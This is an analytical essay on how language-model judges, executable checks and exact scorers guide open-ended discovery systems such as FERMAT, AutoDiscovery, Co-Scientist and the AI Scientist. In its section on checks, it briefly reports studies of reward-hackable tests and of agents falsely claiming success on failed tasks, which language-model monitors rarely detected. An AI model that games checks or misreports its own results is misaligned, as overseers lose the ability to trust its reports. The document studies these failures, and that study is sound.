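Results from other systems don't settle the question. In Intelligent Go-Explore, GPT-4 was good at choosing where to return, but it knew the goal of the game. OMNI-EPIC's archive also helped, but the program picked examples from it by similarity rather than a judge's verdict. Gangloff's judge did little better than chance at picking out important definitions, whose value lies largely in what people build on them.

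Records of clades give each stepping stone a measured value, so a researcher could directly test whether a judge recognizes promising ones. The researcher could show the judge the code of several early agents, ask it to rank them by how good their best descendants will be, and compare its ranking with one based on the agents' own scores. Existing archives aren't enough, since agents with high scores got more children and so had more chances to produce a good descendant. Every agent tested would need the same number of children.

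Ten agents with five children each would need 50 evaluations. By Zhang and colleagues' estimates for 60 tasks, the evaluations would cost about $17,500 on SWE-bench or $250 on Polyglot with o3-mini, plus the cost of writing the changes. One generation of children would miss an agent whose value appears only after several further changes, so a full test would have to follow each agent's descendants for more generations.

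## What can executable checks and exact scorers add?

Counting how many tasks an agent's children solve replaces a guess about its promise with a measurement. An executable check, meaning any code that a search runs on a candidate to establish one fact about it, can do the same for some other parts of a judge's work. Which parts depends on the question, because a candidate raises four separate ones:

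| Question | What code can settle | What takes data | What takes judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it valid? | Whether a program compiles or a formal proof is correct | Whether a claim about the world holds in a dataset | Whether the formal statement captures what somebody meant |
| Is it new? | Whether the archive already holds an identical item | Whether anybody has published it | Whether a small difference matters |
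| Is it achievable? | Whether an agent has completed the task | Whether an agent can learn it with more training | How much training to spend before giving up |
| Is it worth having? | Nothing directly | What later finds built on it | Everything else |

In Crafter, for example, the game can confirm that an agent has collected nine pieces of coal, and a program can confirm that the archive has no identical task, but neither fact makes the task worth practising. A single success shows that a task is achievable, but no number of failures shows that it is impossible, because the agent might succeed with more training.

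A single verdict of "interesting" or "boring" combines the four answers. If a judge rejects a research idea, the verdict doesn't show whether the idea is wrong, old, impossible or pointless.

### Building a theory one move at a time

Mathematics is the easiest place to separate the questions, because a prover can often settle whether a statement is true. Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, built FERMAT, an environment in which a program develops a theory from a few basic definitions. The theory is a graph of definitions, conjectures and theorems, with arrows showing which items the program made each one from. Each move applies a rule to existing items or asks a prover to settle a conjecture. Nine rules make definitions, and a short sequence of them goes a long way:

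- Repeating "add one" $n$ times gives addition.
- Repeating addition, starting from zero, gives multiplication.
- Setting the two inputs of multiplication equal gives squaring.
- Asking whether some $z$ exists with $x \times z = y$ gives "$x$ divides $y$".
- Fixing $x$ at 2 gives "$y$ is even".

Each definition comes with a formal statement, lists of examples and non-examples, and usually a Python function that tests it on particular numbers. For "divides", (2, 4) is an example and (2, 3) is not. Four more rules make conjectures from definitions, proposing that one property implies another, that two properties are equivalent, that nothing has a certain property, or that only the things on a given list have it.

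For number theory, the automatic theorem prover Z3 then has two seconds to prove each conjecture or find a counterexample. Its results don't depend on opinion, but hard conjectures stay open when the time runs out.

Finding interesting statements is harder than finding valid ones, since the rules can produce endless true statements of no interest. FERMAT blocks a few of the dullest moves, such as negating a negation or conjecturing that a property implies itself. Beyond that, it relies on a measure of interestingness, a function $\mathcal{I}(m, S)$ that gives an item $m$ a numerical score based on the current theory $S$. At each turn the program scores all the definitions, draws several with a preference for high scores, and tries a sample of the moves that apply to them. It then scores the results and draws one to add to the theory.

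### Evolving the measure

AM and HR, the earlier theory-building programs, relied on measures that people wrote. Tsoukalas and colleagues let a language model write them and let the environment decide which are good. They compiled a list of known mathematics, with 180 entries for number theory, mostly from an introductory textbook, and 67 for a finite field, a number system with only 27 elements. The best measure is the one that leads a search to the most entries:

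$$\mathcal{I}^* = \arg\max_{\mathcal{I}}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R_t\right]$$

Here $R_t$ is 1 if move $t$ produces an entry on the list and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later finds count. In practice, a measure's score is the average number of entries that a search finds in 60 seconds.

EvoAbstract, the method that improves the measures, shows GPT-4o-mini some high-scoring programs and asks for a better one. It generates two new programs in each of 64 rounds and tests every program on 16 searches. Every eight rounds, GPT-4o-mini also picks out useful pieces of code from the best programs and adds them to a library that later programs can use. Without the library, the method is a small-scale version of DeepMind's FunSearch.

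The table gives the average number of entries found. "Comprehensibility", the best of HR's hand-written measures, is one divided by the number of steps it took to construct a concept.

| Measure | Starting from zero, "add one" and equality | Starting from basic arithmetic | Finite field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| Comprehensibility | 8.2 | 8.6 | 5.4 |
| Five hand-written measures, equally weighted | 6.6 | 5.9 | 3.9 |
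| GPT-4o without feedback, average of 64 | 5.3 | 6.5 | 2.4 |
| GPT-4o without feedback, best of 64 | 8.2 | 9.5 | 3.5 |
| Evolution without the library | 10.2 | 22.4 | 11.3 |
| Evolution with the library | 9.6 | 24.0 | 9.8 |

Evolution roughly doubled the best hand-written score in the finite field and nearly tripled it in arithmetic. In the first column its lead is only about two entries, and some of that may be luck, because the method picks the best of about 128 programs after testing each on 16 searches. Adding the library made no reliable difference. With it, evolution scored 1.6 entries higher in arithmetic, but the standard deviation across those four runs was 10.5, and in the other two settings it scored slightly lower than without the library.

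The GPT-4o rows are the most relevant to language models as judges. GPT-4o did little better than random moves when it wrote measures of interestingness without seeing how they performed. One of its measures rewarded concepts for being many steps from the starting point and for having many connections. New concepts always score well on those features, so the search built more and more convoluted ones. The weaker GPT-4o-mini did much better when it could see which measures had worked, although it also had twice as many attempts.

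### What a learned measure contains

The best program that the method with the library evolved from the smallest starting theory adds up ten weighted scores. The largest weight, 0.2, goes to "influence", which is the number of an item's ancestors and descendants divided by one more than the number of concepts and conjectures in the theory. An item with three ancestors and six descendants in a theory of 20 concepts and 9 conjectures scores 9/30, or 0.3. Smaller weights go to features such as the variety of rules in the item's history and whether it has a proof. The program then multiplies the total by 1.3 for a definition and 1.2 for a conjecture.

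Some parts of the measure don't do what their names suggest. The "uniqueness" score removes a concept's non-examples from its examples, but nothing can be both, so the subtraction has no effect and the score is close to 1 for any concept with plenty of examples. Another score divides the number of examples by one more than the number of non-examples. A property with 40 examples and 3 non-examples gets 10, which adds 0.5 to the total after weighting, more than influence can add. Unless a later step caps this score, the measure strongly favours properties that are true of almost everything.

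Anyone can find these oddities by reading the code, and the measure gives the same answer every time. A model's verdict offers neither advantage. But the program is no more justified than a verdict. It was kept because searches that used it found more entries on the list.

### Rewarding the past

The list is also the method's main limit. A search gets no credit for finding a concept that is not on the list, even one better than anything in the textbook, and evolution will discard a measure that steers the search toward such concepts. The counts are slightly inflated because the list includes several versions of the same idea. For example, it defines "even" both as divisible by two and as the double of some number.

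Still, this is a more demanding use of history than asking a judge to recognise theorems that people admire. A measure in FERMAT uses only structural features, so it cannot rely on remembered names, and it has to assign value to the steps that lead to a known result. Gangloff's features could predict which finished theorems mathematicians had singled out, but the measures in FERMAT must work on unfinished theories.

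Each of the three settings had its own evolved measures, so the results don't show whether a measure would help in a field whose list it had never been tested on. A simple test would be to evolve a measure on number theory and run it on finite fields. Even if the measure helped there, the result would show only that past fruitful concepts have something in common.

The searches also found far less than a textbook covers. Those that began with the smallest starting theory reached addition, multiplication, divisibility and the function that counts a number's divisors. Those that began with basic arithmetic reached powers and prime numbers, but by the time a search had defined primes, its theory was so large that useful moves involving them were hard to find among the rest. In the finite field, searches found the operation of adding an element to itself three times, but not the theorem that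 the result is always zero.

### Surprise as a reward

Few fields have a prover, but many have data. *AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) uses data to measure how far an experiment changes a model's beliefs. The system receives a dataset but no research question. GPT-4o proposes an experiment and a hypothesis about its outcome, writes Python code to run the experiment, and analyses the output.

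The system also asks GPT-4o 30 times whether the hypothesis is true, both before and after the experiment. If $k_1$ of the $n$ answers are "true" before and $k_2$ after, it represents the two states of belief as probability distributions:

$$\text{before: } \mathrm{Beta}(1+k_1,\ 1+n-k_1), \qquad \text{after: } \mathrm{Beta}(1+k_1+k_2,\ 1+2n-k_1-k_2)$$

Bayesian surprise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, between the belief distributions before and after the experiment. It counts only if the average belief crosses one half. Suppose GPT-4o outputs "true" 24 times before the experiment and 3 times after. The average falls from 25/32, or 0.78, to 28/62, or 0.45, so the surprise counts. If it outputs "true" 10 times after the experiment instead, the average is 0.56 and the surprise is set to zero.

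The formula includes the model's earlier belief because the model doesn't account for it by itself. In a small test, GPT-4o's belief that health strongly predicts lifespan started at 0.96. After it read 25 statements in favour and 25 against, its answers averaged 0.51, about what the balanced statements alone would suggest. Using the formula to combine its answers from before and after reading gives 0.74.

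A tree search uses surprise as its reward. Each new hypothesis builds on a chain of earlier ones, and the search favours branches that have produced surprises but still tries less explored ones. Over 21 datasets with 500 hypotheses each, it found 5 to 29 per cent more surprises than the competing methods. When the reasoning model o4-mini replaced GPT-4o, it did no better than a greedy search.

### Did people share the surprise?

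Agarwal and colleagues took hypotheses from four datasets and showed each one to three people with master's degrees or doctorates in scientific and technical subjects. They compared searches with four rewards. One was Bayesian surprise, and the other three came from asking GPT-4o directly whether a hypothesis was surprising, interesting or useful. The interest and usefulness scores are average ratings from 0 to 1.

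| What the search rewarded | Share that surprised people | People's rating of interest | People's rating of usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian surprise | 67% | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4o's direct rating of surprise | 11% | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o's direct rating of interest | 15% | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o's direct rating of usefulness | 21% | 0.73 | 0.78 |

People shared the surprise in 67 per cent of cases, at least three times as often as with any direct rating. The survey recorded people's belief in each hypothesis only once, so "surprised" presumably means that the experiment contradicted that belief. The 67 per cent figure is a little doubtful, because the paper also groups the raters by how well they knew the subject, and the shares for the three groups are all lower, at 64, 66 and 62 per cent. No average of those shares could reach 67, so the overall figure must come from a different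 calculation or contain an error.

The two columns on the right hardly vary. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that interest and usefulness are too subjective to serve as rewards. But the same numbers are also evidence against using surprise as a substitute for interest, since a search that found far more surprises did not find hypotheses that people thought more interesting. Bayesian surprise is a good measure of whether a result is new to an observer, but it doesn't measure whether the result is worth having.

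Selecting for surprise also favours errors. If a search tested 500 false hypotheses at the usual 5 per cent significance level, about 25 would appear to be true. A model that had rightly doubted them would be surprised, and the search would then build on them. In the paper's own check of 175 experiments from one dataset, 98 per cent were judged faithful to their plans, but a faithful experiment can still produce a chance result. Rerunning the surprising experiments on data the search had not used would remove many of these errors.

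### A novelty judge in front of an exact score

When an exact scorer exists, a language model can save work by filtering out candidates that aren't novel, while the scorer still determines which of the rest are best. Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025) describe such a filter in *ShinkaEvolve*, a program-writing system that Gideoni and colleagues later compared with simple baselines. Before running a new program, the system compares an embedding of its code with those of earlier programs in the same population. If the highest similarity is above 0.95, a language model reads the code and judges whether the difference is meaningful. The system runs and scores only the programs that pass this filter.

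On a problem of packing 26 circles into a square, filtering programs by embeddings alone clearly improved the search, because it stopped near-copies from using up test runs. Adding a language model as a judge improved the search only slightly more, though it had little room to help, since it was given only the few programs that the embeddings had already flagged.

The design limits the harm a bad verdict can do. The search wastes one test run if the judge passes a near-copy and loses one candidate if it rejects a useful change. The judge can't push a bad program to the top, because the score determines the ranking. OMNI-EPIC's judge has more influence because no exact score can correct its verdicts on which tasks are worth training on.

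A filter like this is most useful when each test run takes a lot of compute. In another experiment, Lange and colleagues searched for a better way to spread work among the parts of a language model. Scoring each candidate meant training a model with 556 million parameters, so they could run only 30 rounds. Someone also has to define the score, and Lange and colleagues acknowledge that their system works only on problems with a clear numerical objective.

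### Interestingness from statistics alone

A search can also do without a language model's judgments. Totis, Pozanco and Borrajo (2025), in *Unveiling Interesting Insights*, search tables of data for patterns and score them with fixed formulas. Following earlier work, they divide interestingness into four parts. Relevance depends on what the user wants to know, surprise on what the user expects, and novelty on what the user already knows. Only peculiarity, how much something differs from its peers, can be calculated without information about the user, so they measure that.

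Their search selects, combines, filters and groups columns, then fits simple models such as decision trees and clusters. Each kind of model has its own formula. For a decision tree that predicts categories, interestingness is

$$\text{accuracy} \times \text{balance} \times \text{coverage}$$

where accuracy is an F1 score, balance is the normalised entropy of the categories (1 if they are equally common), and coverage is the share of categories that the tree can predict. A tree with an accuracy of 0.9 on two equally common categories scores 0.9. If one category makes up 95 per cent of the rows, balance drops to about 0.29 and the score to 0.26. The formula rightly discounts the second tree, because always guessing the common category would look accurate too.

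To test the search, Totis and colleagues planted patterns in artificial datasets and counted how many it found. Random search often found more of the planted patterns than guided search did, most clearly in the largest dataset, which was the opposite of what they expected. Guided search reported more patterns in total, but many were slight variations on strong patterns it had already found, such as the same relationship with an irrelevant column added.

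Totis and colleagues point out that the planted patterns were mostly independent of one another, which favours a broad, shallow search. Even so, the result suggests that replacing the judge may not be enough to stop homogenization. No language model scored anything here, and the search still filled up with variations because each one scored nearly as well as the original. An exact score for individual items doesn't encourage variety unless it also accounts for what is already in the archive. Totis and colleagues suggest adding a measure of distance between patterns.

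The search found already known relationships in well-known datasets, such as the link between the length and width of iris petals. This is reassuring about the formulas, but a user familiar with irises would learn nothing new from that link.

### When the check tests the wrong thing

An exact scorer is only as good as its code, and in open-ended search a language model often has to write that code. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) distinguishes a test's correctness from its strength, two properties that researchers have to measure separately. An incorrect test rejects good work, while a weak one accepts bad work. OMNI-EPIC's success code, which agreed with human viewers 72.7 per cent of the time, had both faults.

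Newer models may write better checks. In *SEES* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the success functions for 18 simulated robot tasks. On 900 recorded attempts, these functions scored between 95.9 and 98.2 per cent on four measures of agreement with the benchmark's official functions. They also required success to last for three consecutive steps, so that a brief, accidental success would not count.

The comparison is easier than OMNI-EPIC's in two ways. First, the tasks already had clear instructions and a documented simulator, whereas OMNI-EPIC's model also had to invent the tasks and their worlds. Second, the robot in the recordings had not trained on the new functions, so it had no chance to learn to exploit their loopholes.

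When a task has a known correct solution, a program can easily test the check by running it on that solution. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) ran model-written software tests on known correct solutions, and 65 of the 105 tests with a clear outcome rejected them. Some of the faults were trivial, such as a wrong file path, but one kind of test required the opposite of what the documentation described. A search that invents its own tasks has no known solutions, but it could write a few obvious successes and failures for each task and require the check to sort them correctly.

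Even when executable checks are poor, asking a model whether something worked is not a good substitute. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied agents that report success when the state of their environment shows that they failed. In some parts of a customer-service benchmark, agents reported success in 45 to 48 per cent of their failures. Five language models, given several different prompts, tried to detect these false reports from the records, and none exceeded an AUROC of 0.65, where 0.5 is chance. Code can inspect the final state, for instance whether a booking has changed, without interpreting what the agent wrote.

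### Failures worth keeping

A correct check can still harm a search that discards everything that fails it. Agarwal and colleagues found this in their own system. In the example above, an experiment that moved the average belief from 0.78 to 0.56 received no reward, just like one that changed nothing. In a February 2026 revision, they replaced the all-or-nothing reward with one proportional to the change in belief, because many hypotheses near the threshold held useful information.

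How useful a failed program is depends on how it failed. A program that doesn't compile may have only a typing error, so OMNI-EPIC lets the model try to repair it. The Darwin Gödel Machine drops new agents that can't edit code. This keeps the archive usable, but it may also discard agents that had a good idea and only a small fault.

A failed attempt at a valid task gives a search different information than an invalid task does. OMNI-EPIC's agents learned far fewer tasks when the generator no longer saw earlier failures. FERMAT keeps disproved conjectures in its graph, marked as false, with a counterexample if the prover found one. A search that stores each check's result with the candidate, instead of only using it to decide what to delete, can learn from broken candidates without building on them.

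## What results have outsiders confirmed?

Code can confirm that a program runs or that a proof is correct, but a research idea usually needs people or a laboratory to confirm it. Evidence that a find is worth having can come from five sources, listed here from weakest to strongest:

1. the judge that guided the search
2. another language model
3. the researchers who built the system
4. independent experts, preferably without knowing where the find came from
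5. an experiment, a proof, or use by other people

The order is only a rough guide. Experts who spend a few hours on a paper can miss a fault that its developers find in the code. An experiment can show that an idea works without showing that it is new, and the people who run it may be collaborators of the developers. The most closely examined cases are systems that generate research ideas and use a model's judgment to filter them.

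### The AI Scientist

The AI Scientist, from Sakana AI and several universities, writes complete machine-learning papers. One of its senior authors, Jeff Clune, also co-authored OMNI and OMNI-EPIC. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) describes the second version, which proposes research ideas from a broad prompt and searches a database of papers to check that they are new. It then writes and runs a branching tree of experiments. A language model chooses which working experiment to refine next, based on its results, training behaviour and plot quality.

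Yamada and colleagues submitted three of these papers to a workshop on negative and unexpected results at ICLR 2025, with the organisers' consent. The workshop received 43 submissions. Reviewers knew that some might be machine-written, but not which. One of the three papers scored 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, enough for acceptance. The other two scored too low to be accepted. The team then withdrew the successful paper, as agreed beforehand.

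People did much of the selecting. The system proposed about 20 ideas, and the team changed the prompt to get about 20 more with practical applications. They picked three of the 40, ran the system several times on each, and submitted the best manuscript for each idea. No one edited the papers, so the research and writing were the system's work. But the result doesn't show whether its own judge could have picked a good idea from the 40. Yamada and colleagues say they wanted to learn whether at least one paper could pass, not how often papers would.

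One acceptance out of three is also a modest result. Yamada and colleagues estimate that workshops typically accept 60 to 80 per cent of submissions. At 70 per cent, three ordinary papers would have a 97 per cent chance of at least one acceptance, and on average about two would be accepted.

Peer review is also a noisy test. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, cite two experiments at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in which two committees reviewed the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Developers can also submit many papers and report only the acceptances, though Yamada and colleagues reported all three of their results.

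The accepted paper tested a way to help neural networks handle new combinations of familiar parts, and reported that it didn't work. Reviewers praised its clear account of the failure. But when Yamada and colleagues examined the code, they found that the training and test data overlapped by about 57 per cent, which could make the results unreliable. The paper also describes one of its graphs incorrectly and makes a claim that another graph contradicts. Neither of the two reviews they published mentions the overlap, and one of those reviewers reported low confidence. Yamada and colleagues concluded that the paper was good enough for the workshop but that none of the three papers met the standard of a main conference.

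*Nature* has since published a paper on Sakana AI's AI Scientist. Publication is evidence that referees found the account of the system sound, but it doesn't confirm the findings in the papers the system writes.

### Co-Scientist's tournament

Google's Co-Scientist relies much more heavily on a judge. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025), a scientist states a research goal, and the system proposes hypotheses, reviews them using web search, and ranks them in a tournament. It then combines, simplifies or improves the winners, and adds the resulting hypotheses to the tournament alongside the old ones. All the parts run on Gemini 2.0.

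The tournament uses Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare their strength. Every hypothesis starts at 1,200. When two hypotheses meet, the model picks a winner, after a simulated debate if both rank highly. The winner's rating goes up and the loser's goes down. In the standard Elo system, the expected chance that A beats B is

$$P = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are their ratings, so a lead of 100 points means a 64 per cent chance of winning.

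Across 203 research goals, the ratings of the best hypotheses rose steadily as the system used more computing time, so the model rated its later hypotheses above its earlier ones. But later hypotheses build on earlier winners, and the system adds a summary of the judge's recurring criticisms to its other prompts. The hypotheses would tend to suit the judge better even if their scientific value stayed the same. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that the rating is not an independent measure of truth.

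"Towards an AI co-scientist" tests its tournament ratings on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with known answers. Answers with higher ratings were more often correct, and the top-rated answer was right 78.4 per cent of the time. This supports the tournament as a way of finding correct answers, but GPQA doesn't measure whether a hypothesis is new or worth testing.

In a second test, closer to research, the system had to rediscover the hypotheses of 200 recent biology papers without access to them. Its reviews barely separated correct proposals from incorrect ones, with an AUROC of 0.521. The AUROC rose to 0.597 when the reviewer also had guidance from earlier reviews. These figures measure the written reviews, not the tournament, but the reviews help decide which hypotheses survive.

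Four other models, two from OpenAI and two from Google, rated Co-Scientist's output above that of three ordinary models. Biomedical experts showed a weaker preference when they ranked the four systems' answers to 11 research goals they had written, without knowing which system wrote which answer. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36 on a scale from 1 (best) to 4, compared with the 2.5 expected if the experts had no preference. The other three systems must have averaged about 2.55, so Co-Scientist led by only about a fifth of a place.

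In a larger study, nine cancer specialists rated 78 of the system's proposals for new uses of existing drugs and mostly gave them high marks. However, an oncologist had already removed the implausible ones, and the specialists all worked at one institution.

### From the ranking to the laboratory

Gottweis and colleagues also tested some hypotheses in experiments, mostly on acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. People chose what to test in most of these cases:

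| What the laboratory tested | How people narrowed the list | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Existing drugs for leukaemia | Oncologists picked 5 of the 30 top-ranked | 3 of 5 inhibited leukaemia cells |
| Drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence for leukaemia | Experts reviewed the list and took the top 3 | 1 of 3 inhibited leukaemia cells |
| Combinations of two or three drugs | 7 combinations that the system proposed | 2 worked better together in both cell lines, 4 in one line, 1 in neither |
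| Targets for treating liver fibrosis | Experts selected 3 top-ranked targets | Drugs for 2 of 3 reduced fibrosis in miniature lab-grown livers |

These experiments are the strongest evidence for any system that filters research ideas by model judgment, because persuasive writing can't affect the results of a cell experiment. But not all of them confirm new ideas. Binimetinib, one of the three successes in the first group, had already shown limited benefit in a clinical trial of leukaemia patients. Co-Scientist proposed using it earlier in treatment, which the cell experiments could not test.

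KIRA6, the success in the second group, is a better example of a new suggestion. Researchers had already explored its target in leukaemia, but not with this drug, and the system's own review rated the idea as only moderately novel. KIRA6 halved growth in one leukaemia cell line at a concentration of 10 nanomolar, compared with 180 in the non-leukaemia control cells. Two other leukaemia lines took 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, more than the control cells, so the drug is selective for some leukaemias at most. Gottweis and colleagues stress that success in a dish doesn't guarantee success in patients.

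The best-known result concerns how resistance genes spread between bacteria. A group at Imperial College London had discovered, but not yet published, that certain pieces of DNA carrying these genes spread between species by attaching to the tails of many different phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. The group gave Co-Scientist a little background and asked how the DNA spreads. Two days later, Co-Scientist's top-ranked hypothesis was the same mechanism.

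This is the clearest case of the judge working as intended, because it ranked the right hypothesis first without anyone choosing from a list. However, the result is a rediscovery, and the people who wrote the question knew the answer. The background they chose, or their earlier publications, may have brought the system closer to it. A stricter test would use many unpublished findings, with each question written by someone who didn't know the answer.

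The leaders of the fibrosis and bacteria studies are co-authors of the Co-Scientist paper, so their experiments are not independent replications. *Nature* published the paper on 19 May 2026 together with one on Robin, another multi-agent research system. Nature Asia reports that both teams emphasise that a scientist would always be in the loop. In Google's continued laboratory work, Schmidgall and colleagues' *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World* (2026) reports that Co-Scientist designed a safer way to make MXenes, a family of very thin layered materials, using a partly automated reactor. The reactor produced a layered material with key structural similarities to the intended one, which is promising but does not prove that the route works.

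### How much did the judge contribute?

Three of the five drugs succeeded, but that means little without knowing how often other drugs would succeed. The main experiments had no comparison group of randomly chosen drugs. Binimetinib is already a cancer drug, so it isn't surprising that it slowed cancer cells in a dish.

The result also doesn't show how much the tournament contributed, because the generator first proposed plausible drugs and the oncologists then chose five of the tournament's top 30 for their likely effect on leukaemia. The tournament added nothing if the oncologists could have found three successes in any list of 30 plausible drugs, but it contributed more than the result suggests if they rejected better drugs from the top 30.

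A fair comparison would give the same oncologists a second list of 30, drawn at random from all the system's hypotheses, and have them pick from both lists without knowing which was ranked. It would also need far more than five drugs from each list. If the random list had produced one success in five, against three in five from the ranked list, the difference could easily be chance. Even if the lists were equally good, three or more of the four successes would come from the ranked list about 26 per cent of the time.

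Language-model judges have been compared with random choice in searches that run entirely on a computer. In Intelligent Go-Explore, letting GPT-4 choose where to return clearly beat choosing at random in BabyAI. But GPT-4 knew the goal of the game and could try again many times. A judge of research ideas usually gets no such feedback before someone has to spend money on an experiment.

### Tracing ideas back to their sources

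Independent experts can also misjudge novelty. In an earlier study by Si and colleagues, experts rated a language model's research proposals as more novel than human ones. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) instead asked 13 experts to assume that machine-written proposals had copied earlier work and to look for the sources.

The experts examined 50 documents, including 36 new proposals that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote with Si and colleagues' system. That system generates hundreds of ideas per topic, puts them through five rounds of pairwise comparison, and then has the model compare each finalist with similar published papers. The other 14 were examples that developers had published to show what their systems could do, four from Si and colleagues and ten papers from the first version of the AI Scientist.

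Experts scored each document from 1 (original) to 5 (a direct copy of one or two papers' methods). A score of 4 meant that much of the method came from two or three earlier papers without credit. Gupta and Pruthi then wrote to the earlier papers' authors and adjusted the scores based on their replies. Of the 50 documents, 12 (24 per cent) had a confirmed score of 4 or 5. Including cases where the earlier papers' authors didn't reply, the figure was 36 per cent. The confirmed cases included two of Si and colleagues' four examples and three of the AI Scientist's ten.

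One proposal's "resonance graph" corresponded to what a 2023 paper called a weighted adjacency matrix. The rest of the proposal's method matched the paper step by step, and the paper's authors agreed that it did. Si and colleagues' expert reviewers had not noticed the match, probably because they were rating novelty and not looking for a source.

Telling experts to expect copying may have made them too suspicious. In four cases, the original authors lowered the score by two points or more, so the confirmed figure is the better one. The study also has no comparison group of human proposals, some of which would surely borrow heavily too. It therefore shows that many machine-written ideas are not new, but it doesn't show whether they are less original than people's ideas. The models are from 2024, and newer ones may copy less or in ways that are harder to detect.

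The study also helps to explain why automatic novelty checks fail. Finding the right paper is harder than comparing it with a proposal. Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise 480 published papers as new proposals. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o were given a proposal and its source, they recognised the copying about 89 per cent of the time. When they had to find the source through a paper search engine, they succeeded only 51 and 69 per cent of the time, respectively. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism detector, and OpenScholar, a literature search system, caught none of the 36 proposals they were tested on.

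Co-Scientist's reviewer also depends on web search to judge novelty. It rated already published hypotheses 6.14 out of 10 for novelty without search and 2.38 with it. That is a large improvement, but a published hypothesis restated in new vocabulary would presumably be harder to find.

### Two papers that their reviewers rejected

Kirgis and colleagues took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026 and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when new data differ from the data given to a model for tables. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to graphics processors. The researchers who wrote the original papers, and who had just spent months on the same questions, then reviewed the agents' papers as if for a conference.

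They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, and their first hypotheses resembled the authors' early ideas. But the agents tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, dropped them when the results were weak, and wrote up the failures. On the data question, the agent tried a few signals and concluded that no useful signal existed, which the reviewer called "a huge leap".

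Throughout the experiment, each agent could have another copy of the model review its draft. In fifteen rounds, this reviewer never recommended acceptance. It was milder than the human experts, usually giving a weak reject, but it found many of the same faults. It listed serious faults among minor ones, though, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. They also gave too much weight to an outside reviewing tool that recommended accepting early drafts. Because both papers were bad, the experiment can't show whether the model reviewer would have recognised a good one.

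Backtracking was another weakness. The agent working on the data question discarded six approaches in its first fourteen hours and never returned to any of them, although it had more than 100 hours left. An archive search would have kept these attempts, but it would still need a way to tell whether an attempt failed because the idea was bad or because the test was.

This evidence is also limited. The reviewers knew that an agent had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. The study covered only two questions, and Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some members of their team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. But when they repeated the data question with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different agent program, they saw nearly all the same weaknesses. The results don't contradict the AI Scientist's workshop acceptance, since a main conference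 sets a higher standard and no one in this study picked the best of many runs.

### Where the results stand

The table lists these results alongside those of systems from earlier sections, with the strongest kind of evidence for each. Outsiders rated the mathematics problems and AutoDiscovery's findings, but nobody tested them further.

| Result | Date and judge | Strongest evidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
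| OMNI, tasks learned in Crafter | 2023, GPT-3 | Experiment, partly repeated by outsiders | Learning curves reproduced, but the filter didn't improve a simpler rule |
| OMNI-EPIC, interesting new tasks | 2024, GPT-4o | The system's own judge | Every learned task approved |
| Intelligent Go-Explore, games solved | 2024, GPT-4 | Experiment by the developers | More games solved than without an archive |
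| Artificial life with CLIP | 2024, CLIP | The developers | New lifeforms, assessed by eye |
| Generated mathematics problems | 2025, no judge in the loop | Independent raters | Average interest of about 60 out of 100 |
| AutoDiscovery's findings | 2025, GPT-4o | Independent raters | 67 per cent surprised people |
| Proposals and papers traced by Gupta and Pruthi | 2024 systems, mainly Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Independent experts and the sources' authors | 24 per cent copied or borrowed heavily |
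| AI Scientist-v2 | 2025, language and vision-language models | Blind reviewers | 1 of 3 papers passed at a workshop |
| Co-Scientist, leukaemia and fibrosis | 2025, Gemini 2.0 | Experiments by collaborators | Several drugs worked in cells or miniature livers |
| Agents' papers in Kirgis and colleagues | 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 | Authors of the original papers | Both rejected |

Outsiders have tested one result from the OMNI family. Sullivan and colleagues' work on Crafter confirms the result of OMNI's original experiment but weakens the case for its language-model judge.

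The evidence for OMNI-EPIC's claims still comes from its developers' own runs. Later systems also have models write training environments, but using a similar method does not test OMNI-EPIC's tasks. An outside group could test them by training some new agents on the tasks in its archive and others on tasks that the judge rejected or a program picked at random, then comparing both groups on tasks that people designed separately.
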